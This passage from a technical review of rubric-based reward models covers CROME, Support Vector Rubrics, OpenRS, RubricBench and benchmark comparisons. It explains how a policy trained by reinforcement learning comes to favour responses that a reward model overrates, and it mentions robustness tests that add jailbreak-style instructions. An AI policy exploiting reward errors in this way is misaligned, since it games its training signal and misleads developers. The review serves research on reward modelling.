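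There is less evidence on how to combine the extra term with the reward for the verdict. MetaJudge multiplies the two, whereas Proxy-GRM and C2 add them. Qiu and colleagues tried seven schemes in which the proxy's result changed the reward for the verdict, and all did worse than addition. One scheme gave 1 when the proxy and the verdict were both right, 0.5 when only the verdict was right, and −1 when the verdict was wrong. They suggest that such schemes make it harder for the model to learn whether its rubric or its verdict caused a change in reward. None of the seven schemes multiplied the two terms as MetaJudge does, and Wang and colleagues compared multiplying them only with rewarding the verdict or the reasons alone.

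## Rubrics for building preference data

Extra rewards for reasoning only work if the reward model writes out its reasoning. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, but a rubric can still shape it through its training data. Developers use the rubric to create preference pairs, or to decide which response in a pair is better, and then train the model on those pairs as usual. The model never receives the rubric, so it runs as fast as any other scalar reward model of its size, but it also doesn't show the criteria behind its scores.

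An ordinary preference label does not record which quality made one answer preferable, a problem that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls causal ambiguity. If the safer answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, adding more pairs of the same kind won't easily separate safety from length. Developers can use a rubric to make pairs that separate the two.

### CROME's one-attribute pairs

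CROME (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) is the main example. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, first posted in 2025. They distinguish causal attributes, which should determine a response's quality, from spurious ones, such as length, which tend to accompany preferred responses.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the rubrics, starting from about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, it received the question and both responses and named five attributes that matter for that question. In response to a further prompt, it listed five specific features that raise or lower each attribute. In a published example, a user wants a table of two possible causes of global warming, and Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, with importance scores from 0.3 down to 0.1. The training loss does not use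 these scores.

Gemini then rewrote the preferred response five times, making it worse on one attribute each time, and the rejected response five times, making it better on one attribute each time. In the less accurate version, for example, greenhouse gases warm the planet because they "make the sky brighter". Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better of the two is labeled as preferred.

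For the ibuprofen question, a developer could delete the bleeding warning from response A and label the original as better. Both versions use technical wording and neither names an alternative painkiller, so those qualities cannot explain the label. The developer could create a second pair by adding the warning to response B and labelling the new version as better.

A rewrite meant to change one attribute can change others too. In the global warming example, Gemini lowered clarity by removing the explanation of how each cause warms the planet, which also made the answer less complete. *CDRRM* (2026) identifies overlapping criteria as a common fault of earlier rubric-generation methods. Rewrites can also change surface features such as length. For example, deleting the bleeding warning makes response A shorter.

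### Tie pairs

A reward model could therefore still learn from these pairs that longer responses are better. CROME counters this with tie pairs, which teach the model to give two responses the same score. It takes two responses to one question, places them under an unrelated question, and labels them equally good. In one published example, two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about computer communication standards. Similarly, response A and its shortened version could appear under a question about repairing a bicycle tyre. Neither would answer that question, so the longer one should not score higher.

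A more obvious tie pair would be response A and a reworded version with the same content. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes CROME's tie pairs as samples in which only superficial features change, which fits rewording better than swapping the question. Srivastava and colleagues tested rewording only as a variant, because a rewrite can change the content by accident. If a rewrite simplified "can cause serious bleeding" to "can upset your stomach", the tie label would teach the model to ignore a real difference. Swapping the question avoids this risk and doesn't require developers to list the surface features in advance.

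### The loss for each kind of pair

The original pairs and the one-attribute pairs use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie pair is

tie loss = −½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and the version without the warning 0.9. The Bradley–Terry loss is −ln σ(0.3) = 0.55, and training lowers it by widening the gap. If the two versions' scores differ by 0.8 under the bicycle question, the tie loss is 0.77. This loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal, so training closes the gap. The total loss adds the two losses with equal weight. The published formula has a minus sign before the tie term, which would reward a larger gap. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite aim.

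Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also gave a theoretical argument in the first version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Under idealised conditions, the part of the error that shrinks with more data is roughly proportional to

√(ln(k + ℓ) / m)

where k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of one-attribute pairs. With five causal attributes, an increase from 100 to 1,000 spurious ones would raise this part of the error by only about 22%. But the argument assumes that changing a causal attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged, which is not true of length when a rewrite deletes a warning.

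### Accuracy and robustness

The team trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise one on Gemma-2-9B. The pairwise model reads both responses together and predicts which is better, without writing any reasoning or scoring either response separately. The table shows preference accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over three training runs. RRM here is an earlier method that creates extra pairs using responses to other questions, without a rubric. It is unrelated to the RRM among the 13 methods in *The Rules of the Game*.

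| Model type | Training data | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Original pairs | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Scalar | RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Scalar | CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |
| Pairwise | Original pairs | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
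| Pairwise | CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The paper's headline result is the pairwise model's 5.3-point gain over RRM. The scalar model gained 2.0 points and did worse than RRM on difficult chat comparisons. Both models improved most on safety. The amount of data does not explain the pairwise gain, because giving RRM 50% more data left its average at 82.6%.

On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, CROME averaged 63.6%, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for training on the original pairs. It beat RRM on factual accuracy (65.3% to 55.8%) but scored below both alternatives on mathematics and precise instruction following.

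One robustness test measured length bias on 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. CROME's pairwise model picked the correct response in 83.2% of them, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for a model trained on the original pairs.

Another test, reWordBench, alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or inserting irrelevant text. The team rebuilt it from its published description because the data was not available. CROME raised the scalar model's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8% and the pairwise model's from 60.0% to 72.7%. RRM reached 65.7% and 64.7%, respectively.

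For the pairwise model, CROME did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, but most of its lead comes from four alterations. Three add instructions designed to bypass a model's safety rules, and one changes the format of arithmetic answers. The average gain on the other 19 was about 3 points. CROME did 31 points worse than RRM when the alteration appended one code sample to another, so it is not robust to every irrelevant change.

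On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, both CROME models were about half a point less accurate than models trained on the original pairs alone. This drop would be expected if some of the original labels reward surface features that CROME teaches the model to ignore.

### Which pairs produce the gain

Most of the improvement came from the one-attribute pairs. The table shows by how many percentage points pairwise models with different tie pairs exceeded RRM.

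| Tie pairs used in training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| Reworded response | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| Rejected response rewritten to match the preferred content | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched content | +4.6 | +11.3 |

Srivastava and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that every kind of tie pair beat training without any. Two kinds did slightly worse on RewardBench, and the unrelated-question pairs did worse on reWordBench. Those pairs helped mainly on difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy without tie pairs was 7.0 points below RRM's and accuracy with them was 0.7 points above it.

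### Labels from written principles

Developers can also leave responses unchanged and use written criteria only to label them. Shan and Shao credit Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, with pioneering the use of written principles to guide a language model's feedback. People write a fixed list of principles, and a language model uses them to choose between responses. These choices replace human labels in training a preference model, which is a reward model trained on preference pairs.

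For the ibuprofen question, an invented principle might be "choose the response less likely to cause harm". The labelling model can pick response A for the right reason only if it has already learned that taking ibuprofen with blood thinners can cause bleeding. An instance-specific rubric would supply that fact. Shan and Shao point out that methods with fixed principles depend on those principles suiting every prompt.

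A label does not have to be all or nothing. If the labelling model gives response A a probability q of being better, the loss can use that probability:

loss = −[q ln σ(d) + (1 − q) ln σ(−d)]

This is the Bradley–Terry loss when q = 1 and CROME's tie loss when q = 0.5. When q = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.39, so training preserves the labelling model's uncertainty instead of pushing the scores ever further apart.

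### Distilling rubric scores into one number

Instance-specific rubrics can produce labels in the same way. In the conversion Xie and colleagues describe, a judge scores both responses on the same rubric, and the response with the higher total wins. Equal totals are a tie. Response A wins the ibuprofen pair by 0.73 to 0.55, but the label would be the same if B had scored 0.70 or zero. Developers cannot recover the criterion marks from the label, so Xie and colleagues favour training on the marks.

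*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses rubric scores to build preference pairs for a policy that works with images. A judge marks each criterion three times, and the median becomes the final mark. This removes occasional errors but not ones the judge makes every time. The same procedure could label pairs for a reward model.

Labelling both responses in 60,000 pairs with rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria takes 900,000 judgments, and this only has to be done once. Scoring the 320,000 medical responses from *Rubrics as Rewards* would take 2.4 million judgments with explicit aggregation, or 320,000 passes through a scalar model. Using the scalar model would save about as much again in each further training run.

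It is less clear how much of a rubric judge's accuracy a single-score reward model keeps. The Critic Rubrics model learned from o3's marks and is much faster than o3, but it still has a separate output for each feature. The probes that Xie and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's marks also take little compute, but they need the criterion as input. Neither experiment compares a single-score reward model with the rubric judge that labelled its data, and published figures for that comparison are hard to find.

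CROME provides indirect evidence that a trained model can outperform the model that helped make its data. CROME's pairwise model scored about 88% on RewardBench, compared with 85.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash when used directly as a judge. But Gemini judged without a rubric, and CROME also learned from UltraFeedback's original labels, so the comparison does not measure how well a scalar model retains rubric judgments.

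### When a rubric's mistakes become labels

If a rubric omits the bleeding warning, no one-attribute pair will target it. A wrong criterion can do more harm than a missing one. In the global warming example, Gemini listed "omission of essential details or context" as a feature that increases conciseness. With the ibuprofen question, Gemini could follow that criterion by deleting the bleeding warning and labeling the shorter response as better. A developer could see and correct the mistake in a written rubric, but it would be harder to find in the finished reward model, where it is only a small influence on billions of parameters.

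The choice of attributes matters. Accuracy fell substantially when Srivastava and colleagues built the pairs around emoji, length, formatting, fluency and grammatical voice instead. Using Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini to write the rubrics and responses lowered CROME's RewardBench average from 87.8% to 85.2% and its reWordBench accuracy from 73.1% to 67.9%, though both scores remained above RRM's.

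CROME has two safeguards. First, a language model checks whether each rewrite made the intended change. In the global warming example, it approved nine of the ten rewrites and rejected the one meant to improve conciseness. Then a reward model trained on the original pairs scores the new ones, and CROME discards the easy ones. A pair with a clear winner stays only if this model gives the preferred response less than an 80% chance of being better. A tie pair stays only if the model gives one response more than a 70% chance of being better. Together, the two steps reduced the training set from about 21 times the size of the original data to 3.5 times.

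But the second step selects for difficulty, so it will keep a mislabeled pair whenever the reward model correctly disagrees with the label. Catching these errors depends on the first check. Srivastava and colleagues do not report how accuracy changes when either step is removed.

OpenRubrics can check a rubric against an existing preference label, but CROME's rewritten pairs have no independent label. Checking against labels may add little accuracy, though. In the DeepSeek-GRM experiments, filtering GPT-4o's principles against the test labels themselves raised its accuracy by only about two points.

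Developers can still test a finished model by scoring response A with and without the bleeding warning. If the scores hardly differ, they have found a fault. To fix it, they have to not only correct the rubric but also remake or relabel the affected pairs and retrain the model. For models of CROME's size (2 to 9 billion parameters), one training run took 10 to 16 hours on eight GPUs.

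## How accurate rubric-based reward models are

Most accuracy figures so far come from developers who tested their own methods on benchmarks they chose. RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RubricBench allow some comparisons between methods, but base models, training data and scoring rules differ between papers.

### How the benchmarks score an item

*RewardBench* (2024) consists of preference pairs, so random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives most prompts one correct and three incorrect responses, and a reward model earns the point only if it ranks the correct one first, so guessing scores 25%. A model that ranks the correct response above any given incorrect one 80% of the time would score 51% (0.8³) if the three comparisons were independent. Leading models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original.

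The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subsets: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether a response answers the question the user asked) and ties. The final score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so the 160 prompts on precise instruction following count as much as the 495 on focus.

The ties subset contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. If red gets 2.0, green 1.7 and brown 1.0, the model passes both tests. If green gets 1.2 instead, the order is still correct, but the model fails the second test because the gap between red and green (0.8) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.2).

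JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the judge each pair twice, swapping the order, and record a winner only if both verdicts agree. RubricBench also consists of pairs but adds a human-written rubric for each prompt, so researchers can test a judge with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself and with the human-written one.

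Scores that two papers report on the same benchmark may come from different tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the ties subset of RewardBench 2, sets aside 500 of the remaining items for development, and shows the judge all four responses at once. Jia and colleagues compare the correct response with each wrong one separately, in both orders. Malik and colleagues try two prompting methods for each generative model and report the better result.

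### Comparing the families

The table shows one or two reward models for most of the points in training where a rubric can be used. The figures come from the benchmarks' developers, Jia and colleagues, CROME's developers, and *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). LMUnit is a judge that scores a response against short written tests. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a scalar model that uses no rubric.

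| Reward model | Use of a rubric | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | None | 84.1% | 80.0% | 61.0% |
| LMUnit, 72B | Input | 82.1% | – | – |
| ArmoRM, 8B | Prediction target | 66.5% | 59.7% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, 7B | Model's own output | 58.4% (without ties) | – | 46.0% |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | Model's own output | 63.5% (without ties) | – | 48.6% |
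| MetaJudge, 30B | Reward term | – | 82.0% | – |
| CROME, 9B | Training data | 63.6% | – | – |

Skywork leads on two of the three benchmarks, and no rubric method of similar size comes close. But the table does not show that rubrics make reward models worse. Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from about 26 million preference pairs, while CROME started from about 60,000. An earlier Skywork model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.1% on RewardBench 2, 11 points less than the new version. The base model matters too, since the Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.4%, almost 6 points below the one built on Llama. These differences are larger than most of the gains that developers attribute to rubrics.

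Controlled experiments by Malik and colleagues support the same warning. When they trained their own scalar reward models, Skywork's preference data helped most with focus and safety, and data from the Tulu project helped most with factuality. On mathematics, the base model mattered more than either dataset, and a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat ones based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. A fair test of a rubric therefore has to keep the judge fixed and change only the rubric, as RubricBench was designed to allow.

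### RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected pairs from existing sources, including HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE, a benchmark that includes votes by chatbot users. They kept a pair if it was difficult in at least one of three ways:

- The prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon.
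- The worse response looked better. It was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting, or sounded more confident or professional.
- Judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they assessed the pair.

This left 1,147 pairs, of which 36.5% are general chat, 23.9% code, 23.8% science and mathematics, 8.8% instruction following and 7.0% safety. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. The rubrics have two to ten yes-or-no criteria, usually four to six.

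The table shows how often seven general-purpose judges picked the preferred response under three conditions.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
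| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Self-written rubrics helped every judge, but usually by only a few points. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, and the stronger judges gained nearly as much from them as the weaker ones. Since the judge is the same in both cases, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in writing the criteria rather than applying them.

The scores near or below 50% are weak evidence of how these judges perform on ordinary prompts, because many of the pairs were chosen so that the worse response looks better. The selection may also have lowered the scores of language-model judges more than those of scalar models, since one filter was designed to find pairs on which judges reason badly.

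The low scores also depend on the instructions given to the judge. On the same benchmark, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, 16 points higher than Zhang and colleagues found, and 51.8% with a rubric it wrote itself. The two teams disagree on whether writing a rubric helps this judge. Their results with human rubrics are much closer, at 84.7% and 83.1% for GPT-OSS-120B.

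More computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and revising a rubric repeatedly did not help either. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, far higher than with a complete rubric it wrote itself.

### What goes wrong in self-written rubrics

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five automatic methods with those written by human annotators. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations. That term is too strong, because it would include sensible requirements that the annotators left out. Recovering more human criteria didn't always lead to better verdicts. CheckEval had the highest recovery rate, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge it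 scored 53.8%, compared with 57.8% for the prompts from OpenRubrics.

Individual criteria were also rated for strictness and necessity. Of the model-written criteria, 17.9% received the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones. Models also wrote more criteria that were strict but unnecessary (13.7% versus 8.4%).

In one example, this reverses the verdict. A user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to the format used by the MongoDB database and handles "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric requires the response to admit this and to define which queries it supports. The model's rubric instead requires the code to handle all the cases and to use a particular software library that the user never mentioned. The judge then rejects the honest response and accepts one that falsely claims to cover everything.

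Accuracy falls most on safety pairs when models write their own rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash with the OpenRubrics prompts had the highest overall accuracy of the automatic methods (58.1%), but only 25.3% on safety pairs. With human rubrics, the same setup reached 91.3% on those pairs. The human rubrics include criteria for when a response should refuse, and the self-written ones often don't.

Even with a correct rubric, judges get about 15% of verdicts wrong. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that response B lacked it, but chose B for its better explanation. Judges can therefore treat an essential requirement as one consideration among many, as happens when criteria are combined in a weighted sum. In another case, both responses met every criterion, so the judge invented a new one to choose between them.

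### Support Vector Rubrics

Sun and colleagues argue that self-written rubrics fail because they describe good responses in general, while a judge needs criteria that separate two similar responses. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns such criteria from preference pairs without modifying the judge.

A language model reads pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, with the preferred response marked, and proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better. Merging similar criteria leaves about 1,000. The judge then compares two responses on a criterion i and produces a number z(i). If only one response passes, z(i) gets 1 or −1, depending on which one. The judge also chooses the better response on that criterion, which adds or subtracts 0.25.

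The margin between responses A and B is

F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α_M w_M z_M

where w is a criterion's overall weight and α is its relevance to the prompt. A small network predicts α from the words in the prompt and sets most values to zero. Suppose that three criteria matter for the ibuprofen question and that the products of α and w are 0.6 for the bleeding warning, 0.2 for plain language and 0.2 for the referral. A passes the first and fails the second, B does the opposite, and both pass the third, where the judge slightly prefers A:

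F = 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55

A positive margin means that A wins. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on F, which is 0.46 here, plus a penalty for selecting near-duplicate criteria. After each round, the method finds pairs with a wrong verdict or a small margin. These "support pairs" are named after the borderline cases that determine the boundary of a support vector machine, a classical classifier. A language model writes new, subtly flawed responses for these pairs, and the method derives further criteria from them. After three rounds, it freezes the bank. For a new prompt, it selects six criteria before the judge reads the responses.

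With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method scored 82.8% on RubricBench. The same judge scored 55.2% without a rubric, 59.0% with a rubric it wrote itself and 83.1% with the human-written rubrics. Four other judges using the same bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

The learned rubrics are nearly as accurate as the human ones, but largely for different reasons. The two led to different outcomes on 26.8% of the pairs. Both led to a wrong verdict on 42 pairs, compared with about 33 expected if their errors were unrelated.

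The ablations suggest that the weights matter more than the contrastive wording that Sun and colleagues emphasise. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when the criteria came from the usual question of what makes a good response, but to 64.3% when the six selected criteria were weighted equally. Using only the criterion with the highest weight gave 81.5%.

The method's choice of criteria is also surprising. Code and science make up nearly half of RubricBench, but code criteria account for only 32 of the 45,693 selections that the paper counts, and science criteria for two. Accuracy on code still rose from 58.7% to 83.4%. General criteria must have produced this gain, possibly by penalising padding. In an example from the paper, criteria against unrequested additions correctly favour a short email reply over a longer one. Such criteria would do well on a benchmark that deliberately includes pairs in which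 the worse response is longer. The training and test data also share a source, HelpSteer3, from which RubricBench took some of its pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test data, but this would not remove preferences that the annotators had in common.

The large gain disappears on benchmarks with more ordinary pairs. The table shows the average of 12 scores from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 without ties, and RM-Bench.

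| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 90.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with Support Vector Rubrics | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric | 87.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with self-written rubrics | 78.5% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 69.6% |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 68.1% |

The learned rubrics improved the judge's average by 0.2 points, while self-written ones lowered it by 8.5. The learned rubrics had larger effects in particular domains. On precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, they raised accuracy from 67.5% to 81.9%, compared with 64.1% for Skywork. On safety, they lowered it from 83.3% to 72.4%, compared with 96.7% for Skywork. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria in the bank concern safety, because HelpSteer3 contains few pairs that involve refusals.

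The comparison with Skywork may also be uneven. Sun and colleagues say they report pairwise accuracy throughout, but their RewardBench 2 figures for Skywork almost match Skywork's official results for picking one response out of four. If they scored the other systems on single pairs, those systems had an easier task.

### Can an unmodified judge do as well?

Jia and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about untrained judges with their system, OpenRS. The judge receives a meta-rubric, a set of instructions on how to write criteria, which ones take priority and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair of responses, the judge lists the most important differences, writes weighted criteria based on them, and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. A program calculates the weighted average of the scores.

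For the ibuprofen pair, the bleeding warning might have a weight of 5 and a verdict of 2 for response A. Naming an alternative might have a weight of 2 and using plain language a weight of 1, each with a verdict of −1. A would then win with a score of (10 − 2 − 1) / 8 ≈ 0.88. Both responses include the referral, so it needs no criterion. If only one response breaks a rule on safety, facts or instructions, the judge has to use a verdict of 100 or −100, so in practice that response loses.

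With the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the judge, OpenRS averaged 89.4% over RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the Chinese part of PPE. The best open scalar model, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.3% but has only 8 billion parameters. A comparison at equal size, with Qwen3-8B as the base for both, is more informative:

| Benchmark | OpenRS, Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B |
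|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| PPE, Chinese | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| RM-Bench | 92.4% | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench | 89.5% | 73.4% |
| **Average** | **82.6%** | **77.6%** |

The small judge does clearly better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. On RewardBench 2, it scored 26.9% on precise instruction following and 54.2% on focus, compared with Skywork's 49.1% and 96.4%. Its RM-Bench result is still striking, because R3's training raised the same base model to only 81.4%.

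However, the scoring favors OpenRS. If swapping the order of two responses changes the judge's verdict, OpenRS records "Same" instead of a winner. On the Chinese PPE pairs, the 235-billion-parameter judge was 82.3% accurate and undecided on 20.1%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so undecided pairs cannot all have counted as errors. If Jia and colleagues left them out, the judge picked the preferred response in about 66% of all pairs. If each earned half a point, it did so in about 72%, and 82.3% is the accuracy expected from breaking ties at random. A scalar model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so it rarely benefits from ties on difficult pairs. The 8-billion-parameter judge was undecided on 15.1% of RM-Bench comparisons, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

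Both papers tested GPT-OSS-120B, which allows a rough comparison of rubrics with the same judge. The first three columns come from Sun and colleagues and the last from Jia and colleagues, who used a different scoring procedure. The averages exclude ties.

| Test | No rubric | Self-written | Support Vector Rubrics | OpenRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.6% | 73.2% | 80.6% | 96.0% |
| Precise instructions | 67.5% | 70.2% | 81.9% | 54.0% |
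| Mathematics | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 91.8% |
| Safety | 83.3% | 84.4% | 72.4% | 94.8% |
| Focus | 89.3% | 80.4% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| **RewardBench 2 average** | **80.5%** | **78.7%** | **81.5%** | **82.9%** |
| **RM-Bench** | **88.9%** | **73.3%** | **91.6%** | **91.7%** |

On this evidence, OpenRS adds two or three points to a strong judge's score, a smaller gain than its lead over the scalar model. It makes the judge much better on factuality and safety but much worse on precise instruction following and focus.

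The more puzzling result is on RM-Bench, where self-written rubrics cost the judge 15.6 points and OpenRS gained 2.8. In both cases, the judge writes its own criteria without any change to its parameters. Jia and colleagues' ablations, which use the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, point to several differences in design that could explain this:

| Version of OpenRS | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
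| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No separate step for listing differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Each response scored separately | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Original, unrefined meta-rubric | 85.4% | 74.6% |

One difference is that Sun and colleagues' judge writes its rubrics from the prompt alone, while the OpenRS judge starts with the two responses. Seeing the responses makes it easier to find the criteria that matter for that pair, but, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, it also lets the judge write criteria to fit a verdict it has already reached.

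Another is OpenRS's meta-rubric, which its developers improved using data. A second language model proposed changes to the text and was rewarded according to how many of about 2,000 human-labelled pairs the judge then got right. This raised scores by 5.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 7.7 on PPE. OpenRS therefore still involves training, though not of the judge itself. Support Vector Rubrics also selects criteria from the prompt alone and still avoids the large loss, probably because it has learned from preference pairs which criteria to use and how to weight them.

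The instructions to the judge may also matter. When the judge used self-written rubrics, Sun and colleagues told it to consider only the criteria in the rubric. If the rubric left out the bleeding warning, the judge would have to ignore it too. Without a rubric, they told the judge to consider as many factors as possible. Neither paper tests the effect of this difference separately.

Training the judge therefore seems unnecessary when a large general-purpose model is available, but the rubric needs to be learned from preference data. For developers who need a small reward model that takes little compute to run, a scalar model trained on many preference pairs is still hard to outperform on these benchmarks.

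### What preference accuracy leaves out

Preference accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores responses A and B at 0.90 and 0.20 is as accurate on that pair as one that scores them at 0.51 and 0.50. But the distance between scores can matter for training a policy. Malik and colleagues cite work showing that the variance of a reward model's scores, as well as its accuracy, affects how well a policy learns. Sun and colleagues and *Beyond Rubrics* both leave out the ties subset, the only part of RewardBench 2 that tests distances between scores.

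To find out whether RewardBench 2 scores predict usefulness, Malik and colleagues first had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each question from seven other tests, including tests of mathematics, code and instruction following. The average score of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling.

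Benchmark scores are a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of similar quality, as long as the reward models matched the policy's background.

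Reward models built on a different base model from the policy did much worse, even if they ranked near the top of the benchmark. Changing how strongly the training held the policy to its original behaviour did not remove this gap. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used to train the policy also did much worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using that reward model directly.

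The experiment used conventional reward models, so it does not show whether the same rule applies to a judge that follows a rubric. This matters for systems such as OpenRS, which can use judges from several model families.

The original RewardBench was an even worse predictor of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after reinforcement learning. Among rubric-based models, the more accurate version of ReVeR likewise produced the weaker policy with direct preference optimization.

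## What happens when a policy is trained against these reward models

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new ones, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. If the reward model overrates a kind of response that is rare in the benchmark, the error may barely affect its measured accuracy, but that kind of response may still come to dominate the policy's output.

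A formula shows how fast this can happen. Training often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original policy π₀. The policy with the best balance of reward r and penalty gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose that 1% of the original policy's responses get an undeserved score of 1.0 and the rest get 0.5. Only about 2% of random pairs would include an overrated response. After training with β = 0.1, overrated responses would make up 60% of the policy's output.

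A response can get an undeserved score because the rubric lacks a criterion, such as the bleeding warning, or because the judge credits a criterion wrongly, perhaps by accepting a general remark about side effects as a bleeding warning. These problems need different fixes, since a better judge would still lack the criterion and a longer rubric would not stop the judge from crediting content that isn't there.

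### What a fixed set of criteria can miss

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that every finite, fixed set of criteria misses some possible goal completely. In their setup, a criterion is any function c that assigns a number to a prompt and response, and the reward model is a weighted sum plus a constant:

predicted reward = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + b

By the theorem, for any n criteria a developer picks, there is a true reward R that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them. Even the best weights then predict R no better than giving every response R's average score. In the proof, reward functions are vectors in a space. The n criteria and the constant function span at most n + 1 dimensions, so if the space has more, some reward function is at right angles to all of them. The space has more dimensions if there are enough distinct prompts and responses, which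 is a safe assumption.

Suppose half of the questions about ibuprofen come from patients, who need plain language, and half from doctors, who want technical detail. If half of the responses to each group use plain language, the criterion "the response uses plain language" has no correlation with how well a response suits its reader. Adding the criterion "the question comes from a doctor" does not help a weighted sum, although a rule that rewarded plain language for patients and penalized it for doctors would be right every time.

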